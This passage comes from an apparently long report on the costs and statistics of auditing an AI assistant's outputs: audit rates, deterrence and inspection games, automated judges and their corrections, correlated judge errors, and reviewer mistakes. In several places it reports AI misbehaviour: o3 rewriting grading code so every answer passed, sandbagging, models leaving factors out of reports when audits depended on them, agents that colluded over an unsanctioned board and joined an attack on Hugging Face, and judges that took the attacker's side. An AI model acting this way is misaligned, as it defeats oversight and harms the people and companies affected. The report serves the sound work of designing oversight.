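| 800 | 92% | 2% | $10,400 | $3,200 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | $12,000 | |

The value of the audits is the loss avoided when the company notices a real rise, minus the savings it gives up after a false alarm. The first 400 audits are worth about five times their cost. The next 400 add $2,300 in value and cost $1,600. A third 400 would also cost $1,600 and could add at most that much value, so the company should stop at around 800, or about 0.5% of billing changes. The 10% chance of a rise is a guess. If the chance were 1%, even perfect knowledge would be worth only $1,200 a month.

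Measuring a system tends to cost more as it improves. To keep the margin of error at a fixed fraction of the fault rate, the company needs about twice as many audits each time the rate halves. *The Verification Tax* (2026) examines a harder measurement, whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An auditor who wants precision in proportion to the error rate needs at least four times as many labels each time that rate halves. By the paper's formulas, an auditor who can choose which inputs to test needs only about twice as many. Halving the fault rate also halves the total cost of the faults, so a higher audit rate is harder to justify on a good system unless each fault is very expensive.

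### Deterrence

Audits can also prevent faults by making carelessness risky for the people responsible. The standard economic account comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the offence doesn't pay if

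chance of punishment × penalty > gain.

A modest minimum rate of random audits deters habitual neglect much better than isolated lapses, because the chance of discovering repeated faults can be far higher than the audit rate. If a contractor skimps on one output and the company audits 0.4% of outputs, the penalty has to be more than 250 times the gain to deter this. But if the contractor stops maintaining a set of instructions and 1% of answers go wrong as a result, 300 random audits of those answers have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. A penalty slightly larger than the gain is then enough, provided the company can trace the fault to the contractor.

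In Becker's theory, if offenders care only about the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty, the cheapest policy is to make the chance almost zero and the penalty enormous. Halving the chance and doubling the penalty leaves the product unchanged and saves the cost of catching people. But Becker also reports a common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that mostly agreed. In his theory, this means that offenders like risk, and the cheapest policy involves a real chance of getting caught. A company has a more practical reason to avoid tiny audit rates, since few suppliers would sign a contract with a penalty 250 times the gain from a lapse.

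### The inspection game

Becker's condition treats the audit rate as fixed, but a company that finds no faults will be tempted to stop auditing, and its contractors know that. Game theorists call this the *inspection game*. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a standard version. Someone gains g by breaking a rule and incurs a penalty p if an inspector catches them. Each inspection costs the inspector k, and each catch earns the inspector a reward r. The penalty exceeds the gain (p > g), and the reward exceeds the cost of inspecting (r > k).

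No fixed choice is stable here. If everyone complies, inspections are a waste, so the inspector stops, which makes breaking the rule profitable, which makes inspections worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides act at random:

rate of violations = k / r

rate of inspections = g / p.

Suppose a contractor prepares the file for each refund dispute and can save $2 by skipping the checks on a file. Each skipped check leads to a $200 fault. If an audit reveals the skipped check, the contractor pays $50, and the company can fix the fault in time in 80% of cases, which saves it $160 on average. If an audit costs $4, then in equilibrium the contractor skips 4/160, or 2.5%, of the checks, and the company audits 2/50, or 4%, of the files.

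The 2.5% is the break-even rate for refund disputes, and auditing breaks even at the same rate here. If the contractor skipped checks more often than that, the company would gain by auditing every file, and if the contractor skipped them less often, it would gain by auditing none.

At equilibrium, a harsher penalty reduces what the company spends on audits but not the share of checks the contractor skips, which Ishikawa and Fontanari call the central paradox of law enforcement. Doubling the penalty to $100 halves the audit rate to 2%, but the contractor still skips 2.5% of the checks.

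Ishikawa and Fontanari think the paradox disappears in finite groups of people who copy whoever is doing better. In their simulations, chance eventually drives one behaviour out, and high penalties make rule-breaking more likely to die out. Penalties barely above the gain from breaking the rules also work well, while intermediate ones work worst. But when inspectors are very rare compared with the people they watch, as reviewers usually are, the size of the penalty again stops mattering. The simulations also don't let a behaviour return once nobody practises it, whereas a contractor can start skipping checks at any time.

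The company does better to commit to an audit rate in advance. *Inspection games*, a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes how an inspector gains by announcing a strategy and sticking to it. If the company binds itself to audit slightly more than 4% of files at random, the contractor loses money on average by skipping checks and so has no reason to skip them. The audits cost about 16 cents a file. Without the commitment, skipped checks cost an average of $5 a file, and the audits only break even. Over 45,000 disputes a month, the cost is about $7,000 with the commitment and $225,000 without it.

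The commitment to audit has to last through months in which the audits find nothing. A manager who applies the break-even rule will cut these audits, because under that rule they are a waste when there are no faults left to correct.

The timing of audits also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods and faces someone who can count the visits. Suppose there is one visit in four weeks, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from getting away with it. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first week with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second week, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If the inspector commits to this plan, the other side complies until the visit is used, after which nothing deters a violation. A company can avoid running out of audits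 by drawing them at random from every week's work rather than using up a monthly quota early.

### Whom deterrence applies to

Deterrence works only on someone who expects audits, stands to lose from a bad result and can change their behaviour. A supplier whose contract includes audits and penalties meets all three conditions. If the contract doesn't mention fault rates, the company can still use audit results to support a complaint or a change of supplier, but the deterrent is weaker.

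Staff meet the conditions less uniformly. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a company monitored its call-centre staff during their normal work. A significant fraction took advantage when monitoring fell, roughly as the economic model predicts. A substantial proportion didn't respond at all, and Nagin and colleagues linked the difference to how employees felt the employer treated them in general.

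Monitoring can also harm the parts of a job that aren't monitored. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of the students' work for mistakes. The checks improved the work only when penalties were harsh, but they made the students less punctual regardless of the penalty. Short-term student workers are a poor guide to how a supplier or permanent team would behave, but the result is a reason to check that audited work isn't improving at the expense of unaudited work.

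The AI model itself usually doesn't meet the conditions, because a penalty recorded after an audit doesn't change a model that has finished training.

Audits can change a model's behaviour if their results feed into training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applied audits with penalties during training. The model's win rate, as scored by a judge, rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit, with an uncertainty range of 0.016 to 0.065. A 2% chance of an audit with a penalty of 50 barely helped, giving a win rate of 0.672 compared with 0.666 without audits. Becker's cheap combination of low odds and high penalties therefore did poorly on win rate here too, although it cut the paper's separate "capture index" from 0.41 to 0.20.

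The same experiment compared random audits with audits targeted at suspicious outputs. Both raised the win rate by about the same amount per thousand audits. The targeted rule was harder to budget for, because the model's behaviour changed during training and the rule audited 8.2% of outputs instead of the planned 5%.

A model might also take audits into account because its instructions mention them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested this by having models choose among truthful and untruthful reports on the factors behind an answer. When the models saw the expected reward for each choice, they overwhelmingly picked the highest. They reported truthfully when the chance of an audit didn't depend on the report, and left factors out when it did and omitting them had a higher expected reward. When the models saw only a description of the audit rule and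 had to work out the incentives, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest expected reward.

The paper also calculated the best choice in 600 artificial cases. Truthful reporting was best in all of them when audits were independent of the report, and in 98.4% when a 10% floor of such audits was added to the other rule. This supports a random floor, but only for a system that responds to incentives.

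A single-choice experiment is weak evidence of how an assistant behaves in daily use. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether Becker's theory describes language models. If the theory did describe them, their compliance would depend on the size and likelihood of the penalty, not on the rule's wording. Until there is better evidence, the company shouldn't count on its audit rate to make the assistant itself more careful.

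### Cost per request when traffic grows

Auditing 4,000 outputs a month costs $16,000, or 1.6 cents per request the system handles. Auditing every refund dispute and account action as well would raise that to about 20 cents. Both per-request figures stay the same as traffic grows, provided the company hires reviewers in proportion.

Companies often don't add reviewers as traffic grows. Suppose traffic grows tenfold to 10,000,000 requests a month while the team stays at five reviewers. The audit cost per request falls to 0.16 cents and the audit rate falls to 0.04%, but the margin of error on the overall fault rate stays at 0.30 points.

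Correction audits now prevent a much smaller share of losses. The company has 50,000 irreversible account actions a month, and its reviewers can audit 8% of them instead of 80%. The audits still prevent $640,000 of losses, but the remaining losses rise from $890,000 to about $14.7 million. Five reviewers may therefore be enough to produce a monthly quality report but far too few to protect customers. An operator can guard against this by funding correction audits with a fixed amount per request, so that the budget grows with traffic.

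Generating outputs faster doesn't help if each one must be checked before use. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that search for new knowledge, shows that when checking costs much more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on the speed of checking. It finds no universal formula for dividing money between the two, because the best split depends on how well the system can rank its candidates before checking them.

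### The bill for reading very long runs

The $4 price assumes that a reviewer can judge an output in ten minutes. An agent's run can be far longer, and *NOVA* allows for checking costs that grow faster than an output's length.

Such checks can get expensive when there is a lot of material to review. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated over an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files.

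Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had AI agents do most of the reading. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. That is about $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered analysing the messages. Processing speed was also a constraint, so OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million.

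Human readers would have cost more. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, says the transcripts were as long as roughly 10,000 novels. If a novel takes ten hours to read, reading all the transcripts once at the company's rate of $24 an hour would cost $2.4 million and occupy more than 50 people for a year. METR says that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

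The $400,000 paid for analysis by METR's AI agents, not for human audits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but the investigators' time was still scarce. They could check only part of the analysis because both it and the underlying records were hard to interpret. Some errors went unnoticed for a while, including one in which an agent had missed a large amount of data.

OpenAI's own investigation covered more material at a much lower price per item. By August, OpenAI had used AI to scan over 7 billion logs. Fortune (2026) estimated the computing cost at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, or about 0.06 to 0.2 cents per log. This isn't comparable with METR's figure because a log entry is much shorter than a transcript and OpenAI pays less for its own computing than customers do.

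Machine reading is therefore cheap enough to cover traffic that people can't, but how much human review it can replace depends on the audit's purpose. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, found AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but didn't think them feasible when it is very important to catch nearly every case. Even for these estimates, people have to label some outputs to correct the machine's errors. Choi and colleagues show that if this correction is too uncertain, using human labels alone is cheaper at any price per label.

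### Losses that are hard to price

All the break-even rates depend on a price for each fault, but some losses have no credible price, such as a death after wrong medical advice or the exposure of someone's address to a violent former partner. Becker points out this problem in official estimates of what crime cost the United States in 1965, which priced a murder at the victim's lost earnings and left out the value society places on life itself.

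Sometimes a rough estimate of what a fault costs is enough. Auditing every account action pays if a fault costs the company more than $50, so it doesn't matter whether the true loss is $2,000 or $200,000. For very rare faults, the company can at least calculate how much each one would have to cost for audits to pay. For the ten outputs a month that reveal one customer's details to another, random audits pay only if each disclosure costs more than $500,000. Auditing just the 2,000 outputs flagged by the search, which include eight of the ten, reduces that figure to $1,250, which is low enough to justify the audits without an exact estimate of what a disclosure costs.

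If the company can't put even a rough price on the harm, it can set a limit on how much it will tolerate and find the cheapest way to stay within it. Suppose it will tolerate at most 200 uncorrected wrong account actions a month. The assistant makes 500, so the company has to correct 300. Each fault found has an 80% chance of being fixed in time, so reviewers have to find 375, which takes 3,750 audits and costs $15,000. That is an audit rate of 75%, compared with 100% under the break-even rule.

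But a limit still implies a price. Correcting one more wrong account action would take 12.5 more audits, or $50, so a company that stops at 200 has decided that correcting another isn't worth $50. If it believes each wrong action costs $2,000, the limit is too loose. Calculating this price is a useful check on a limit that someone chose because it was a round number.

Audits alone may not be enough to meet a strict limit. If the company tolerates only 50 uncorrected account actions a month, no audit rate is high enough, because auditing all 5,000 still leaves 100 that it couldn't fix in time. The company would have to require a person's approval before the assistant acts, lower the fault rate, or stop letting the assistant take these actions.

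## Automated judges and the human audits that correct them

An *automated judge* is a model or program that labels outputs, usually all of them, as faulty or sound. If a judge costs 2 cents an output, the company can check all one million of its monthly outputs for $20,000, compared with $4 million for human audits.

Because the judge makes mistakes, the company uses a *two-stage design* in which the judge reads every output and people then audit some of those it flags and some of those it passes. Larger operators may add stages. For its own agents, OpenAI uses several automated layers before a human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

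### What the judge flags and what it misses

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real faults it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs it flags. Suppose the company's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that human reviewers are always right.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 8,370 | 930 | 9,300 |
| Sound outputs | 49,535 | 941,165 | 990,700 |
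| All | 57,905 | 942,095 | 1,000,000 |

The judge is right about 95% of outputs, but only 14% of the outputs it flags are faulty. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by more than 100 to 1, so the 5% of sound outputs it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of faulty outputs it catches. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that passed every output unread would be right 99% of the time.

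The flags are still useful, because a flagged output is about 15 times as likely to be faulty as a random one. The 930 missed faults are much harder to find because they make up about one in 1,000 of the passed outputs. Auditing 3,000 passed outputs at random would cost $12,000 and find about three faults.

Those three faults are the company's only evidence of how much the judge misses. They are consistent with about 190 to 2,750 missed faults a month, which puts the judge's sensitivity between 75% and 98%. If people audited only the flagged outputs, the company would learn how many flags were wrong but not how many faults the judge had missed.

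### Which flags to audit

When audits correct faults, the judge's verdict affects whether to check an output only if it moves that output's probability of being faulty across the break-even fault rate. The table assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every request type.

| Request type | Outputs flagged | Fault rate if flagged | Fault rate if passed | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
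| General questions | 43,400 | 8.3% | 0.05% | 100% |
| Billing changes | 10,050 | 27% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Refund disputes | 3,780 | 43% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Irreversible account actions | 675 | 67% | 1.2% | 0.25% |

Billing changes and refund disputes are worth auditing only if the judge flags them. Account actions are always worth auditing, and general questions never are. The judge therefore needs to read only the 195,000 billing changes and refund disputes, which costs $3,900. Reviewers would do about 18,800 audits for $75,300 and avoid losses of $1.17 million. Without the judge, auditing every refund dispute and account action would take 50,000 audits, cost $200,000 and avoid slightly less in losses.

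The judge also helps if the company can't hire more reviewers. The five it has could audit all 675 flagged account actions and 3,325 of the flagged refund disputes, avoiding about $950,000 in losses. Without a judge, using the same 4,000 audits on account actions would avoid $640,000.

### Measuring the fault rate from both groups

The judge flags 5.8% of outputs, more than six times the true fault rate, so the company can't report that figure as it stands. The simplest repair is to treat flagged and passed outputs as two strata. Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 flagged outputs and 3,000 passed ones, and find 145 faults in the first group and three in the second. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

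5.79% × 14.5% + 94.21% × 0.1% = 0.93%.

The margin of error is about 0.16 points, roughly half that of 4,000 random audits, and reviewers find 148 faults instead of 37. Matching that margin with random audits alone would take about 13,000 audits and cost $52,000, compared with $36,000 for the judge and the 4,000 audits together. The margin is only approximate because the estimate for passed outputs is based on about three faults.

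### Correcting the flag rate with a formula

Another approach uses people to measure the judge's error rates and then works backwards from the share of outputs that it flags. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Flags come from real faults and from false alarms, so

flag rate = sensitivity × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate).

Solving for the fault rate gives

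fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

For the company's judge, this is (5.79% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 0.93%.

The *Rogan–Gladen correction* is fragile when faults are rare, because it subtracts the judge's false-alarm rate from a flag rate that is almost the same size. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 5.2% and the company believes it is 5%. The flag rate is then 5.99%, and the formula gives a fault rate of 1.16%, a quarter too high. If the true false-alarm rate is 4%, the formula gives a negative fault rate. An error in the sensitivity distorts the result less. If the true sensitivity is 80% rather than the assumed 90%, the formula gives 0.82%.

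Reviewers would have to check about 45,600 sound outputs, at a cost of $182,000, to estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.2 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate is small. It also warns against applying one measurement of a judge's errors to several models without justification, so the company should measure the judge's errors again if it replaces the model behind its assistant.

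The correction does have the advantage of staying right on average when the fault rate changes, provided the judge still flags the same share of faulty outputs and the same share of sound ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main argument for the correction. Suppose the assistant's fault rate doubles in April to 1.86%, and the company has human labels only from March. The flag rate rises to 6.58%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 1.86%. If the company instead assumes that 14.5% of flagged outputs and 0.1% of passed ones are still faulty, it gets 1.04% and misses most of the increase.

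That condition may not hold. Lee and colleagues mention that a response's length or style can influence a judge, and an update that doubles the fault rate may well change the style too. Fresh random audits each month are safer because the company doesn't have to assume that anything has stayed the same.

### Adding human corrections to the judge's labels

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's flag rate without estimating its false positive and false negative rates separately. The company has human reviewers check a random sample of outputs, measures how much higher the judge's flag rate is than theirs on that sample, and subtracts the difference from the judge's flag rate on all outputs. If the judge flags 5.79% of all outputs, and its rate on the sample is 4.86 percentage points higher than the reviewers' rate, the company estimates that reviewers would flag 0.93% of all outputs.

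In *active inference*, some outputs have a higher chance of a human check than others. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use an estimator to which each output contributes

judge's label + (human label − judge's label) / chance of an audit,

where a label is 1 for a fault and 0 for a sound output, and the second term counts only if a person audits the output. Suppose each output has a 1 in 20 chance of an audit. A fault that the judge passed and a reviewer caught contributes 0 + 1/0.05, or 20. A false alarm that a reviewer corrected contributes 1 − 20, or −19. The average of all these contributions is right in the long run however bad the judge is, for the same reason that sampling weights work. But a judge that errs often produces many of these large positive and negative numbers, and the estimate jumps around.

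Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out what share of the judged outputs people should check to get the smallest error for a given budget. If every output has the same chance of an audit, the best share is

√( (judge cost / human cost) × MSE / (variance − MSE) ).

The variance is that of the human labels, which is p × (1 − p) when the fault rate is p. MSE is the mean squared difference between the judge's labels and the human labels. For yes/no labels, it equals the share of outputs the judge gets wrong.

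For the assistant, the variance is 0.0092 and the judge's MSE, the share of outputs it gets wrong, is 0.0505. Because the MSE is larger than the variance, people should check 100% of the outputs that the judge scores. In practice, the company would leave the judge out of this estimate and spend the money on human checks. The judge would help here only if its error rate were at least slightly below the assistant's fault rate. With a sensitivity of 90%, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.8%.

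A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be wrong on 0.19% of outputs, and the best share for people to check would be √(0.005 × 0.0019 / 0.0073), or about 3.6%. For $16,000, the company could have the judge score about 97,000 outputs and people check 3,500 of those. The margin would be about 0.15 points, compared with 0.30 for human audits alone at the same price.

If the operator can tell which outputs the judge is likely to get wrong, it should audit those more often. The best probability of auditing an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, and the outputs with the largest expected error are always audited.

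Angelopoulos and colleagues tried both rules on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat those of Claude 2.1. The cheap judge was a small model, and the expensive rater was another AI model that judged each pair ten times, so the experiment did not test savings on human labour. When the researchers set the rules using comparisons of other models, the active rule reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. On a subset of only the pairs where the small model's confidence was highest or lowest, the active rule needed about 50%.

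When there was no suitable earlier data, the expensive rater labeled the first 200 items to set the rules, and the absolute gains were smaller. One dataset in this part of the experiment had human labels on whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document. On that dataset, the active rule did little better than a fixed rate, because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty varied little and weren't very accurate. An operator without a good measure of the judge's uncertainty can therefore use a fixed rate and lose little.

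### Giving a weak judge less weight

The company's judge is too noisy for the basic estimator, but a tuned version called PPI++ can still use it. The estimate is

human fault rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample).

At λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and at λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes/no labels and large samples, the version with the best λ is as precise as estimating the fault rate separately among flagged and passed outputs. When the judge has scored nearly all traffic, the best λ is the difference between those two fault rates. For the company's judge this is about 0.14, so a flag counts as roughly a seventh of a fault.

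The table compares the methods on the assistant. Each uses 4,000 human audits, and the judge reads all traffic wherever a method needs it.

| Method | 95% margin on the fault rate |
|---|---|
| Random audits, no judge | ±0.30 points |
| Random audits, Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.80 points |
| Random audits, untuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.68 points |
| Random audits, tuned version | ±0.28 points |
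| 1,000 audits of flagged outputs, 3,000 of passed ones | ±0.16 points |

Two of the corrections are much worse than ignoring the judge. The tuned version is slightly better, but most of the gain comes from using the judge's verdicts to choose what people audit.

Chen and colleagues found the same order on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used 10% of the votes, about 41 to 49 per comparison, to correct two AI judges. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the untuned one and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The judges were weak, and the same human votes without any judge would have given narrower intervals, about 23 to 26 points by the ordinary formula. Uncorrected judges did worst, and for some pairs of models their intervals never contained the true rate in 1,000 trials.

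### When human labels alone are cheaper

Lee and colleagues work out when a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction works better than using the same human labels for a plain random sample. If the judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, and half the answers are incorrect, it has to be right about 85% of the time. The required accuracy rises steeply as faults become rarer. For a fault rate of 0.93%, their formula requires a judge that is right about 99.1% of the time on both faulty and sound outputs. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition there, though a small model did on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

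In a broader comparison, Choi and colleagues asked AI models to answer 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and to state how likely their answers were to be right. The models were often overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, all eight models were overconfident, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy reached 59.6 points.

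Stated confidence was still useful for sorting answers into strata, which doesn't require the confidence figures to be accurate. Choi and colleagues simulated this stratified sampling 5,000 times for GPT-5.5, which answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. Equal allocation did badly because most answers fell in a few confidence bands. With proportional allocation, 200 human labels gave a typical error of 2.46 points. A plain random sample of the same size would give about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence reduced the error slightly and took almost no extra work.

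They then had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs. Using a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction took fewer human labels than direct auditing in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The best case was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, where direct auditing would have needed 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but correcting its errors took four times as many human labels as measuring GPT-5.5 directly.

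The judge's fees reduce the savings. In the six favourable pairs, using the judge was cheaper overall only if a human label cost more than about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 respectively. At the company's $4 an audit, four of the six would save money.

Even these results make the judges look better than they are, because the calculation assumes that the auditor can obtain the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers without paying people to search for them. That search would be expensive at a fault rate of 0.93%. By the same formula, the company's judge would require about seven times as many human labels as direct auditing.

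But the comparison covers only the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Chen and colleagues show to be the least precise of the main methods, so the judge might still have been useful in the other 50 pairs. An auditor could have sampled more heavily from the answers the judge rejected, or used the tuned estimator. With enough labels to set its weight properly, the tuned estimator should do no worse than human labels alone, though Choi and colleagues note that with few labels the weight can be quite uncertain.

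### AI auditors on agents' logs

An agent's log can be long and ambiguous, which makes it harder to mark than a multiple-choice answer. Hall and Thompson tested judges on MALT, METR's collection of logs from AI agents working on test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of these logs for bad behaviour. Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with two of the original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also added a second set of logs that recorded risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

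At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of cases of *sandbagging*, in which it hides what it can do. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had changed the code that graded its work so that every answer passed. The sandbagging figure may not hold in real use, because researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its recorded reasoning.

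Catching more of the bad behaviour brought more false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate and almost perfect sensitivity would produce that ratio if about 3% of runs were bad. Faults are rarer at the company in the example, where the judge raises about six false alarms for each real catch.

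False alarms also distort estimates of how common bad behaviour is. If 1% of runs are bad, an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 6% of them all. A rise or fall in that uncorrected figure could come entirely from a change in the false-alarm rate.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An operator has to plan for refusals, because outputs without a verdict are neither flagged nor passed. They need a separate group with its own random audits, especially since a judge may be most likely to refuse the most worrying material.

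Open-ended investigation is harder than labelling. *how good are slop vestigators* describes a test in which AI investigators examined the records of an incident. 70% of the score depended on how many of the known findings they reported. The best model, Opus 5, averaged 51.5%, although in some runs it was replaced by an older model partway through.

### Mistakes that judges share

A second judge looks like a cheap way to catch what the first one misses. How much it adds depends on whether the two miss the same faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss as

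m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁)) × √(m₂ × (1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each judge misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

Suppose the company adds a second judge that also misses 10% of faults. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, both will miss 1% of the month's 9,300 faults, or 93. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will miss about 390. Human reviewers won't see these faults if the company assumes that an output is sound whenever both judges pass it.

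Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 models judge true and false statements, using both the models' answers and *probes*, simple programs that read a model's internal states. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Mixing families barely reduced the share of false statements that both judges in a pair accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy made more difference than mixing families. The share was lower for probes than for the models' own answers because probes were more accurate, even though their errors were just as correlated.

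Adding more judges runs into the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Adding a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another class of automated judge made correlated errors, and that passing cases from one to the other helped only slightly.

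Models' mistakes also seem to overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises. A better judge still makes fewer mistakes overall, so this is no reason to choose a worse one. But the faults it misses will increasingly be ones that the assistant's own model would not recognise either.

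Judges can also adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript they are reviewing. During its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, METR saw that GPT-5.6 Sol often did this uncritically. Semafor reported that one AI analyst played down a concern partly because the attacking agent had "approval from the board", but the board was the agents' own message board.

Some errors that judges share can be found without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two judges both accept both statements, they share at least one mistake, whichever statement is true. The company could similarly ask its judges, in separate queries, whether a refund followed the policy and whether it broke the policy. This gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, but it can't detect a judge that consistently accepts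 the wrong statement and rejects the right one. In the study, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, while the contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were false.

Human audits of passed outputs find both kinds of error if reviewers check enough outputs of the right types. Suppose the judge and the assistant misread the same rule about closing accounts. The judge misses 300 of the 500 faulty account actions but still catches 90% of all faults. Those 300 faults cost $600,000 a month. A random sample of 3,000 passed outputs would include only about 15 account actions and perhaps one fault, so the judge's overall sensitivity would look normal. Auditing 300 passed account actions instead would cost $1,200 and find about 20 faults. The random floor for each request type should therefore include outputs the judge has passed.

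### What to give the judge and what to leave to people

A judge's advantage over a monthly sample is speed. It can flag a wrongly closed account within seconds and reveal a change in the traffic within a day. The company handles about 33,000 requests a day, so the daily flag rate has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. If the fault rate doubles, the flag rate rises from 5.8% to 6.6%, a rise of six standard errors. The same doubling would give the 133 outputs that people audit each day two or three faults instead of one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

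But the flag rate rises by the same amount if the fault rate doesn't change and the judge's false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 5.8%. That might happen if customers start asking about a new product that the judge's instructions don't cover. People have to audit a few hundred recent outputs, both flagged and passed, before the company attributes the rise to the assistant.

How far a judge can replace people also depends on how clear the written standard is and how serious a mistake would be. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* accepts replacement in low-stakes settings with a well-defined standard, but treats expert ratings as the reference in areas such as safety and mental health, where deciding what is acceptable requires a value judgment. A wrong answer about opening hours costs the company $5 and is easy to recognise, so a judge plus a small sample of human checks is enough. For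 account actions, people should audit even the outputs that the judge passes, because finding one fault in every 400 is enough to cover the cost of the audit.

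## Errors made by human reviewers

The calculations so far have assumed that reviewers' verdicts are correct. Suppose the company's reviewers miss 30% of the faults they read and never mark a sound output as faulty. Their 4,000 random audits will show a fault rate of about 0.65% when the true rate is 0.93%. Auditing more outputs would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this underestimate.

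A change in the reviewers can also look like a change in the assistant. If reviewers miss 10% of faults one year and 30% the next, the measured rate falls from 0.84% to 0.65% even though the assistant is no better. With 48,000 audits a year, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.11 percentage points, so the company would report a statistically significant improvement.

False alarms raise the measured rate, and because most outputs are sound, even a low false-alarm rate can noticeably raise it. If the same reviewers also mark 0.3% of sound outputs as faulty, the measured rate is 0.95%. This is close to the true rate only because the two errors happen to offset each other, and nearly a third of the reported faults are false alarms.

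### Rare faults are easy to miss

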